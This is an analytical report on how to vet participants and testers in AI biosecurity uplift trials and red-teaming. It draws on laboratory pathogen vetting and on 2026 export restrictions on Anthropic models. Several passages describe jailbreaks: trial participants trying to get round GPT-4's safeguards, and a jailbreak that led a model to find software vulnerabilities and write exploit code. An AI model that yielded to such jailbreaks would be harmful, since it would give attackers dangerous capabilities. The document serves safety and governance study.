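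Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift by dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. If only people with AI can do the task, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues think such a result warrants the highest level of scrutiny, because the system has turned someone incapable of a harmful task into a possible threat. In a trial, that person is a volunteer, who may still have the skill after the trial ends.

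Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons. This was one reason Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. Zhang and colleagues don't report how Anthropic chose or checked the participants.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

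OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gives the most detailed public account of vetting in such a trial. OpenAI ran the trial with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and did no laboratory work.

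The students with AI used the ordinary GPT-4. The experts with AI, about 25 people, used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing.

OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents. Participants had to pass a criminal background check, sign a non-disclosure agreement and give informed consent through Gryphon's ethics review process. Gryphon also trained them in confidentiality and in the risks of research that can be used for good or harm. OpenAI doesn't say how it found the participants, what the background check covered or whether anyone failed it. It also doesn't mention a separate identity check, references, questions about conflicts of interest, or any contact with participants after the trial.

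The experts worked at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones and a proctor watched their screens. Proctors also supervised the students live, but OpenAI reserved the secure site for experts because some of them had access to the research model. They could use it only during the experiment, over an encrypted connection.

OpenAI doesn't list anything it hid from participants. Their training included a warning that what they produced could help an adversary carry out an attack, so they must have known roughly what the study was about. OpenAI withheld the full list of tasks and the scoring guide from the public, but doesn't say whether participants saw their scores. It would be better if they hadn't, because they could learn from their scores which of their ideas would work.

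The training also covered common jailbreaks. OpenAI observed that participants with the ordinary GPT-4 spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its safeguards, so they got some practice at jailbreaking as well as at finding dangerous information. Participants without GPT-4 also practised finding that information, and OpenAI was surprised by how much of it could be found with a quick search.

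On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with the research model scored 0.88 points higher than experts with only the internet. For students the difference was 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though it noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

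### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written answers can't show whether someone could do the work by hand. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

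The team advertised at Boston universities, on social media and recruitment platforms, and at community events. Participants had to be adults, know enough English to follow the safety rules, and have no more than two weeks' practical experience of the relevant laboratory work. The team excluded anyone who couldn't complete the safety training, refused random assignment or refused to follow the rules. These criteria protect the participants and the experiment, but they would not keep out a careful person with bad intentions. The paper does not mention an identity check, a criminal record check or a non-disclosure agreement.

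The trial was much stricter about supervising participants than about admitting them. According to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, trained safety officers watched participants continuously. Participants used computers and phones that the team supplied and monitored. The team blocked email and messaging, and banned participants from studying the subject at home. These restrictions were mainly meant to stop participants from getting outside help, but they also made it harder to send material out. The paper describes the chat logs as research data and doesn't say whether anyone searched them for signs of bad intent.

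Such a search would have been worthwhile, because the AI models ran without the usual safety classifiers. OpenAI had allowed only vetted experts to use a model without refusals. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, gave their models to people who had answered an advertisement, although the models' training may still have made them refuse some requests.

An outside ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the study. Advisers on virology, biosecurity and national security commented on its design, assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Ethics boards mainly protect participants, and biosafety committees mainly prevent laboratory accidents. The paper doesn't report whether the advisers discussed the risk of a participant misusing what they learned.

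Participants knew which group they were in. The team gave them goals without instructions and didn't tell them which materials to use or how the equipment worked. It presented the tasks as separate challenges, and the paper doesn't say whether participants knew how the tasks fitted together.

Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 and 12 per cent. People with AI tended to get further through the individual steps, and the team estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The last follow-up was on the study's last day, so the published results don't cover what participants later did with their skills.

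### Where the publications are silent

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices written and coding problems in biology. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, and nearly 90 per cent of those with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, attempted a harmless experiment. Four of the five with AI finished it within two tries. By the paper's count, so did three of the five without AI.

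| Study | Criminal record check | Promise of secrecy | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 100 experts and students | Yes | Non-disclosure agreement | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues, 153 novices | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices | Not mentioned | Participants agreed not to share the questions | Not mentioned |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 10 employees | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

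Participants may have been screened even if a study doesn't mention it. Los Alamos presumably screened its staff when it hired them, so participants recruited there have already had some vetting. Researchers also tend to describe participants to show that their results are valid, and a criminal record has little to do with that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) calls for reporting participants' expertise in biology and experience with the model for the same reason.

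The Frontier Model Forum helped to pay for the trial by Hong and colleagues. In *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Forum promised an ethics board's consent process and a review of the results by independent biosafety and national security experts before publication, but it didn't mention background checks. For future studies, the Forum could require researchers to report which checks they ran. This would cost almost nothing and reveal little to a dishonest applicant.

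### What harmless substitutes can hide

The most obvious protection is to replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones. Hong and colleagues chose low-risk materials, including a virus that doesn't cause disease and can't reproduce on its own. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that a task must stay safe when participants make mistakes, since two harmless substances may be hazardous when combined.

Using harmless tasks makes the results harder to interpret. Active Site acknowledges that the virus in its trial is generally simpler to build than influenza. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, so a novice who succeeded might still fail at a real attempt. If a harmless task is so easy that most people manage it without AI, the trial can't detect much uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making such tasks harder by limiting time, leaving out materials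 or mislabelling samples. But how much AI helps people with these obstacles may be weak evidence of how much it would help them with a dangerous pathogen.

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test how well their harmless substitute tasks predict performance on other tasks. They suggest that results on a substitute should account for more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks before anyone uses it to predict performance on more distant ones. This would improve on guesswork, but it could still leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers also can't check how well the harmless tasks predict performance on the dangerous one without running the experiment they are trying to avoid.

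Even a well-validated harmless task can teach participants dangerous skills. It predicts success at a dangerous task largely because both need the same skills, so a participant who masters the harmless task has gained them. Researchers would learn little about attackers from a task that taught nothing an attacker could use. They can leave out details about a particular pathogen, but participants who master the substitute task will still gain the general skills it requires.

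Universities teach general laboratory competence to large numbers of students without criminal record checks. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 95 novices passed one of the core tasks, 42 of them without AI. Someone who wanted these skills to do harm would learn more from a course with a teacher than from eight weeks in a laboratory where nobody would explain the equipment. Light screening was therefore defensible for the laboratory work, but less so for access to models without classifiers.

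### Dividing the work among tasks, people and graders

Researchers can also choose tasks whose answers don't fit together. OpenAI based each of its five tasks on a different process and biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon. In one exercise, Zhang and colleagues instead had participants work for up to 13 hours on six linked parts of a single design problem. Linked parts are more realistic, because an attacker has to make each stage work with the next, but they also show each participant more of the whole process.

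A stricter method is to give each person only one stage. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most participants with a science background did only one task, though apparently not for secrecy. The drawback is that researchers then have to estimate how many people could complete every stage, and multiplying the success rates for each stage can give far too low a figure. Active Site reports that 55, 18 and 12 per cent of people without AI succeeded at the three core tasks. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 1.2 per cent would pass all three, but 6.6 per cent did. For people with AI, the rates were 69, 16 and 18 per cent, which suggest 2 per cent, but 5.2 per cent passed all three.

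Part of the gap arises because participants had to pass one of the core tasks before they could start another. The rest is probably because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. If researchers had divided the tasks among different people, they would have underestimated how many individuals could do everything. They might also have concluded that AI raised the success rate by about two thirds, when slightly fewer people completed the sequence with AI than without it.

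Graders may learn more than any participant. In OpenAI's trial, one specialist scored the answers, a second confirmed the scores and an AI model checked them again. With 100 participants and five tasks, each specialist may have read nearly 500 answers, including the best ones. Not knowing which answers came from people with GPT-4 protected the results from bias but didn't limit what the graders could learn. OpenAI doesn't say whether the graders passed the same checks as the participants, though one had worked on biological threats for more than ten years.

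A developer could give each grader the answers to only one task, but it would then need more specialists, and none of them could judge whether a participant's answers together formed a workable plan. OpenAI's five tasks were unrelated, so there was no such plan to judge, and the main drawback would have been the expense of more specialists. In the laboratory trial, staff could measure most results by testing samples of harmless material with instruments, so grading revealed little sensitive information.

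### Controlled machines and smaller trials

Using a monitored computer in a locked-down room makes it difficult for participants to copy a model's answers, but they can still remember them. It also makes participants less like real attackers, who can take their time and use whatever tools they like. OpenAI limited sessions to five hours, which probably mattered little, since only two of the 100 participants ran out of time. It also switched off GPT-4's web browsing and data analysis for security reasons, and acknowledges that these could have made the model noticeably more useful. Hong and colleagues' ban on messages and homework also made their trial less realistic, because a determined novice would study at night and ask people for advice.

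OpenAI also kept its trial small so that fewer people would see the material. It pointed out that every repetition exposes a new group, and that other developers would run their own trials. But a small trial can miss a real effect. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial, researchers would need roughly 1,050 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that AI doubles the rate. About 106 would be enough for a fivefold increase, the smallest effect that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a safety concern. Detecting a doubling may be worth exposing another 900 or so people to harmless laboratory tasks, but probably not to answers from a model that never refuses.

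Developers could reduce the total by sharing trials. Hong and colleagues tested models from three companies with one group of participants. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run that trial, recommends large studies about twice a year, with cheaper tests of each new model in between. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from a model's test scores and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying.

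Testing the model alone avoids exposing participants to dangerous skills. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so a developer can learn much about performance on written problems without participants. But excellent written answers don't guarantee success in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, but when it was one of the models available in the trial by Hong and colleagues, its users still mostly failed the core sequence.

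### Are experts safer participants?

One argument for recruiting experts is that they already know the material. If a virologist reads a dangerous answer she could have written herself, the trial has hardly changed what she can do. Experts also have work histories that a developer can check, and usually have more to lose. On this view, OpenAI was right to give its unrestricted model to experts and not to students.

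Even experts may gain dangerous skills in a trial, because they know their own field and a biological weapon would involve several. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, experts working without AI averaged 22 per cent on a demanding virology test, while novices with AI averaged 28 per cent. The comparison isn't fair, because the experts had at most half an hour per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, but it suggests that experts still have plenty to learn from a good model.

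Experts may also make better use of what they learn. Hong and colleagues suggest that they are better than novices at spotting a model's mistakes and asking precise questions. OpenAI found that its experts asked more detailed questions than its students, and the experts' measured gain was more than three times as large. The comparison is inconclusive, because only the experts had a version of the model that didn't refuse requests, and neither group's gain was clearly distinguishable from chance.

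A small gain in an expert can matter more than a larger gain in a student. OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a threshold for increased concern. An expert who would have scored 7.5 without AI would pass that threshold with the average expert's gain of 0.88, while a student who would have scored 4 could gain two points and still reach only 6. For screening, what a participant can do at the end of the trial matters more than how much they improved.

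Expertise is therefore a poor reason to relax the checks. OpenAI's experts needed the secure site more than its students did because of the model they used and what they could do with its answers. For novices doing harmless laboratory tasks, an identity check and a confidentiality agreement would probably be enough, plus a criminal record check if the models run without their usual safeguards.

METR wants researchers to start designing trials that test whether AI helps teams of experts develop new weapons. It expects these trials to need more careful oversight than the novice trial. It also expects expert teams to be harder to recruit, so suitable people whom strict vetting rejects or deters will be hard to replace. Researchers could lose fewer of them by recruiting from laboratories that already assess whether their staff are suitable to handle dangerous pathogens.

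## Laboratory vetting for dangerous pathogens as a model

Staff at American laboratories must pass federal vetting before they handle anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus. The rules come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and an agency of the Department of Agriculture run jointly. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals, plants or farm products. Like red teamers, scientists who study these agents have to work with something dangerous to make others safer. In 2024, the program had 230 registered organisations, more than a third of them academic, and 8,902 people with an active FBI assessment.

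### From a forged letterhead to an FBI check

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of microbes. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how the supplier told Harris that only established laboratories could order, and how he then faxed it false information on forged letterhead. Harris later phoned to complain about the wait, and his comments about his planned experiments made the staff suspicious. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law forbade him to acquire plague bacteria, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

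Confirming that the laboratory existed would have stopped Harris. The first federal rules, which took effect in 1997, made laboratories register if they shipped or received select agents, but not if they only kept agents they already had. This gap became obvious in 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories held the bacteria, and CDC could supply only a list that was probably incomplete. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession and use, and required checks on individuals.

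According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the process now begins when the employer's Responsible Official submits the name of someone who needs access. The government issues an identifying number for that person, who fills in a form and gives fingerprints. The official reviews and signs the form, and the organisation sends everything to an FBI unit. The FBI says its analysts then search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases. They report whether any legal ground for exclusion applies, and CDC or the Department of Agriculture decides on access.

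Most of the grounds come from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which bars anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It also bars fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and anyone whom an authority has ruled mentally incompetent or committed to a mental institution. It excludes citizens of countries that the US government lists as repeated supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Under the 2002 law, the government can also refuse people whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism, involvement with a violent organisation, or working for a foreign power.

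The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* describes the assessment as an "electronic records check", not a judgement of character. Most applicants can predict whether they will pass, which makes it fairer than an ethics score. But Nathan Labenz, the Sora artists and the contract worker in the Mythos case would probably have passed both this assessment and an ordinary background check.

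### Extra checks for the most dangerous agents

In 2010, the president ordered officials to identify the agents that someone could most easily use to cause mass casualties or serious economic damage. They chose 13, including anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and smallpox virus, and called them Tier 1. About half of registered organisations now have permission to hold at least one of them.

An employer must judge whether each person is suitable to have access to Tier 1 agents. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* lets each organisation design its own procedure within employment and privacy law. An employer might review someone's criminal, work and education history, much of which it may already have from hiring them. Even after FBI approval, the employer can limit a person's access to what the job requires.

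The employer must also keep assessing people after it admits them. Staff need a way to report worrying behaviour, including their own, and Morse notes that they get a yearly briefing on insider threats. The Federal Select Agent Program encourages employers to let people give up access temporarily, for example during a long illness, and doesn't require employers to report this to the government. That makes it easier for people to admit they are struggling. The rules do not specifically require employers to monitor anyone's medical problems or medication.

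Continuing checks are necessary because people change. The Federal Select Agent Program's examples of insider threats include impostors, people under coercion, and a legitimate worker who misuses an agent after "a significant life changing event". The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) points out that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening.

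The FBI also continues to check people it has cleared. In 2009 an assessment was valid for up to five years, but the FBI received automatic notice if an approved person was arrested, and had begun comparing names with its databases about every six months. Colleagues are more likely than these checks to notice a grievance or a breakdown.

### Bruce Ivins and the warnings nobody followed up

Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on the anthrax vaccine, had access to anthrax bacteria at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he had posted the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

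A federal judge later authorised the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a group of psychiatric and forensic experts, to study Ivins's mental health records and draw lessons for preventing future attacks. In March 2011, the panel reported that it found the FBI's case persuasive and that Ivins's history should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens (Bend Bulletin, *Psychiatrists agree*, 2011). The panel believed he had shown signs of instability for decades and wanted revenge as well as personal and professional recognition (Washington Times, 2011).

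Ivins had left his psychiatric history off his medical forms. But he had given background investigators some clues that they did not pursue, according to *Panel*, a CBS News report on a panel's findings. Good Morning America quoted the panel's conclusion that evidence of his disqualifying behaviour was "readily available in the medical record". The Army could therefore have learned about his history even though he concealed it.

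It is less certain that Ivins sent the letters. A few weeks before the panel reported, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from, and that the FBI had overstated the genetic link to a supply Ivins kept. Several members of Congress, including a senator who was sent one of the letters, have argued that he was not solely responsible. The panel doesn't settle the matter, because it worked from the FBI's files after the FBI had already named him as the sender.

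Whether or not Ivins sent the letters, the investigators failed to follow up on what he had told them. Today's FBI check might not have caught this either, since psychiatric treatment does not by itself disqualify anyone. An employer's suitability assessment would have a better chance if Ivins told the truth, a colleague spoke up or somebody read his records. Reading everyone's psychiatric records would be drastic, and might discourage scientists from seeking treatment.

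The panel offered no way to recognise the next attacker, and the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) says that no panel member believed a "bioterrorist profile" exists. Ivins's record looks damning to people who think they know what he did, but many scientists with a history of mental illness or resentment never harm anyone. An employer that excluded everyone with such a history would mostly exclude harmless people.

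### Why most people a check flags are honest

Suppose 1,000 people apply to test a model, and two of them will later betray the developer. A check catches 80 per cent of future betrayers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. On average it will flag 1.6 betrayers and about 50 honest people, so only about 3 per cent of those flagged would betray the developer. The check performs badly because honest applicants outnumber betrayers by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

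| Situation, per 1,000 applicants | Betrayers flagged | Honest people flagged | Betrayers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two betrayers per 1,000 | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |
| One betrayer per 10,000 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.2% |
| Two per 1,000, with a second check on those flagged | 1.3 | 2.5 | 34% |

The second row may be closer to reality in laboratories. At a rate of two per 1,000, well over a dozen of the people now approved to handle select agents would go on to betray that trust. Yet the Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft in 2024, and Morse says there were none among the 727 incident reports filed between 2004 and 2010. The absence of reports is weak evidence, because a scientist could take a tiny sample and grow more elsewhere without anything appearing to be missing.

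A second check, equally accurate and with independent errors, would clear most of the honest people but also some betrayers. The chance that at least one of the two betrayers is cleared would rise from 36 per cent with a single check to 59 per cent with both. The errors would probably not be independent if both checks relied on what applicants said about themselves.

Despite these figures, the single check could still be useful to a developer. Rejecting everyone it flagged would remove 80 per cent of the betrayers and only 5 per cent of the honest applicants, which could be worthwhile if a leak would be disastrous. It would harm the 50 honest people rejected, especially if others learned that they had failed a security check. The developer could instead supervise flagged testers more closely or give them a less sensitive model, so that anyone wrongly flagged would lose much less. The main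 difficulty is that nobody has shown that any check can identify 80 per cent of future betrayers.

### Why NSABB advised against a national programme

After the FBI named Ivins, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) considered, at the US government's request, how to make people with access to select agents more reliable. One option was to require every facility with select agents to run a Personnel Reliability Program like those for staff who handle nuclear and chemical weapons. Such programmes can include a security clearance, psychological tests, a polygraph, drug tests, credit checks and continued monitoring.

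NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against this, mainly because the board found little evidence that the extra tests could identify people who posed a threat. Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board thought detecting malicious intent was extremely difficult, "if not impossible". Debts, affairs and foreign contacts might expose someone to blackmail, but they don't show that the person would give in to it. The board considered credit checks essentially meaningless for a workforce that ranges from graduate students to professors.

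NSABB also feared that a burdensome programme would do more harm than the insiders it was meant to stop. Talented young scientists could choose another field, and research might move to countries with weaker rules. Fewer scientists would then work on vaccines and treatments. The board added that separating these researchers from their colleagues might increase the insider risk.

Some of NSABB's reasoning is less convincing. Fewer than 1 per cent of applicants failed the FBI assessment, which NSABB took as a sign that employers were already weeding out unsuitable people or that the assessment deterred them. But the figure would be just as low if the FBI were looking for things that are rare among scientists and missing the traits that matter. NSABB also said that history suggested the insider risk was very small, but history is a poor guide to rare events, and the board had not been briefed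 on what the anthrax investigation had revealed about vetting.

NSABB recommended attentive managers, close-knit teams and a workplace where people report concerns early, rather than more tests. It expected most worrying behaviour to be a temporary result of something like a divorce or a death in the family, so reporting a colleague should not feel like informing on them. It also wanted staff to know whom to approach with concerns about a senior scientist. The evidence for these measures was mostly the opinion of people the board had consulted, a lower standard than it had applied to psychological tests. Still, the measures cost little and don't exclude anyone.

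The government followed NSABB's advice to distinguish more dangerous agents from less dangerous ones. It went further than the board had wanted by making suitability assessments compulsory for work with the more dangerous group, Tier 1, but it let employers decide how to carry them out.

### Papers per million dollars

NSABB was predicting the effects of a programme that didn't exist. The following year, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tried to measure what the existing rules had done. They counted papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus, matched them with government research funding, and compared the periods before and after 2002. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules do not cover. Morse reports the results:

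| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on the unregulated control bacterium also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the control's increase leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

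Even these smaller figures may exaggerate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Research funding also rose sharply after the attacks, and some of the new money may have paid for work that takes years to produce a paper. Morse worked at CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he isn't a neutral critic, but these objections are reasonable.

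Dias and colleagues found that the field grew after 2002, with more papers, researchers and institutions, although authors also left it faster than in the control group. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but joint work fell in anthrax research that didn't need live, virulent bacteria.

The study is even weaker evidence about vetting alone, because the rules also cover buildings, stock records and transfers. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists complained about paperwork and that money was going on cameras, guards and walls. Scientists had to record exact volumes even when moving samples between containers in the same laboratory. AI developers could copy the personnel checks without these other requirements.

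Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the laboratory where Ivins had worked, told Grant that when she arrived in 1998, she needed about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory. By 2010, she said, newcomers had to go through background checks and psychological and medical tests, and easily waited six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security one. The Army's rules were stricter than the federal ones, so other laboratories may have been faster.

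Scientists seem willing to accept some vetting. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of investigators thought the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI assessment the most effective part of the rules. The survey was presumably less likely to reach people who had given up such research because of the rules.

### What would work for AI testers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) thought reliability programmes suited nuclear material better than pathogens. Most select agents occur in nature, so a terrorist with some training might find one in soil or a sick animal without entering a laboratory. A person can also grow a large quantity from a small sample, whereas nuclear material comes in fixed amounts that guards can count.

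By this reasoning, access to an unreleased model's weights is a good candidate for strict vetting, since an attacker can't get them anywhere else. But weights are even harder to track than a pathogen, because a thief can copy them and leave the original untouched. A jailbreak is more like anthrax in soil, because an outsider may find the same one without a tester's help.

Laboratory vetting also relies on physical security. Tier 1 agents must be behind three physical barriers with an intrusion alarm, and guards check visitors. An AI tester may work alone from home in another country. OpenAI came closest to laboratory conditions in its GPT-4 trial, when it had experts work at a secure site with a proctor. A developer could do the same for the few people who use models without safeguards, but would lose testers who can't travel.

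The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says that a person whose laboratory duties never bring them within reach of an agent needs no FBI assessment, but that an approved colleague should escort them. A developer could adapt this arrangement for a gifted jailbreaker without credentials. The jailbreaker would write the prompts, and an approved employee would run them and report whether each one worked, without sharing any dangerous answers. This would be slow, and the jailbreaker would still know which prompts had succeeded.

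Reporting by colleagues is harder to adapt. It works when people see one another every day and notice that somebody has become angry or withdrawn. A freelancer on a three-week contract has no such colleagues, and the people who know them best may be friends like the Discord group in the Mythos case. Session logs can show an odd pattern of prompts but not personal problems such as a divorce or a gambling debt. An evaluation firm with permanent staff could use much more of the laboratory model. A developer could also let any tester temporarily give up their access without explaining why.

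Vetting that takes six to nine months would be too slow to begin when a week-long test is needed, so developers would have to approve people in advance and keep a list of testers to call on when a model was ready. Laboratories could supply some of these testers, but approval to handle a virus at one institution does not establish that a person can be trusted with other work, and privacy rules may prevent the employer from sharing its assessment's findings.

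A private developer also can't repeat the FBI's check. The law has the FBI search criminal and national security records for select agent applicants, and AI companies have no equivalent right. A government institute might arrange such checks on a developer's behalf. Even then, American databases may contain little about a tester who has never lived in the United States. Any scheme of graded clearance for AI staff would have the same problem. NSABB wanted foreign scientists to be checked just as rigorously without delaying their recruitment, but conceded that information about them could be hard to get.

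Developers could more easily copy the program's openness about its rules. A scientist can read the legal grounds for exclusion before applying and, at least under the 2009 rules, could appeal a refusal. For its cyber scheme, OpenAI could publish any criteria that always disqualify an applicant and have a person review disputed refusals, without revealing how it detects fraud.

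## Nationality and security clearance as tests of who may examine a model

The federal pathogen rules exclude citizens of only a few countries, and they exempt permanent residents. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a far broader nationality test on two of Anthropic's models, barring all foreign nationals from using them without a licence. The restriction lasted 18 days. It applied to customers as well as testers, so officials probably didn't have red teaming in mind, but foreign testers still lost access. Britain's government testers again had trouble getting new models in the autumn.

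### The June order and its reversal

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Project Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account, reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access, anywhere in the world, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

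The order extended to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A company can ask a few dozen testers for their passports, but it can't do this overnight for a model deployed, by Anthropic's account, to hundreds of millions of people.

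After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex. He also exempted the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong users. Lutnick didn't mention Fable and reserved the right to change the licence requirements, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

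The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security risks. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad, so foreign partners still had to wait for the government even though the legal restriction had been lifted.

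### Stated and reported reasons

Lutnick's first letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick apparently gave no facts to support his concern, since Bloomberg and Anthropic both complained that he did not explain it.

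Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak in which Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, publicly gave a similar explanation. He wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026).

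Anthropic disputed the importance of the jailbreak. It said every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It also said researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that had issued the order, so it had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, but this is Anthropic's account of what the researchers concluded.

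The remaining explanations come from unnamed sources. One told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos 5. Semafor also reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release, which would mean that officials changed their minds within three days.

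A ban on foreigners makes little sense as a response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use the same prompt. Anthropic dealt with the Amazon technique by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The ban makes more sense as a response to the reported suspicion about China, but it also shut out people from allied countries. The New York Times called the order "unusually expansive", since it could stop Anthropic's own employees in Canada or Britain from using the models (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*).

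### Foreign testers during and after the suspension

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the groups that attacked Fable's safeguards before launch. The Next Web reports that British government researchers lost access to Fable without warning, and that the Trump administration did not grant Britain the exemption it asked for. It isn't clear whether AISI kept any separate access for testing. CAISI evidently did, since it examined Anthropic's new safeguards before the government lifted the ban.

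Under the second letter, a Canadian employed by a listed American company could use Mythos 5 from 26 June, but the same person working at AISI could not, unless the institute was on the list. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations. In effect, the government stopped screening each user by nationality and relied on the employer instead, as OpenAI does in the Red tier of its cyber scheme. The quoted parts of the letter don't require anyone to check the exempted foreign employees individually.

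Even after the restrictions ended, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance.

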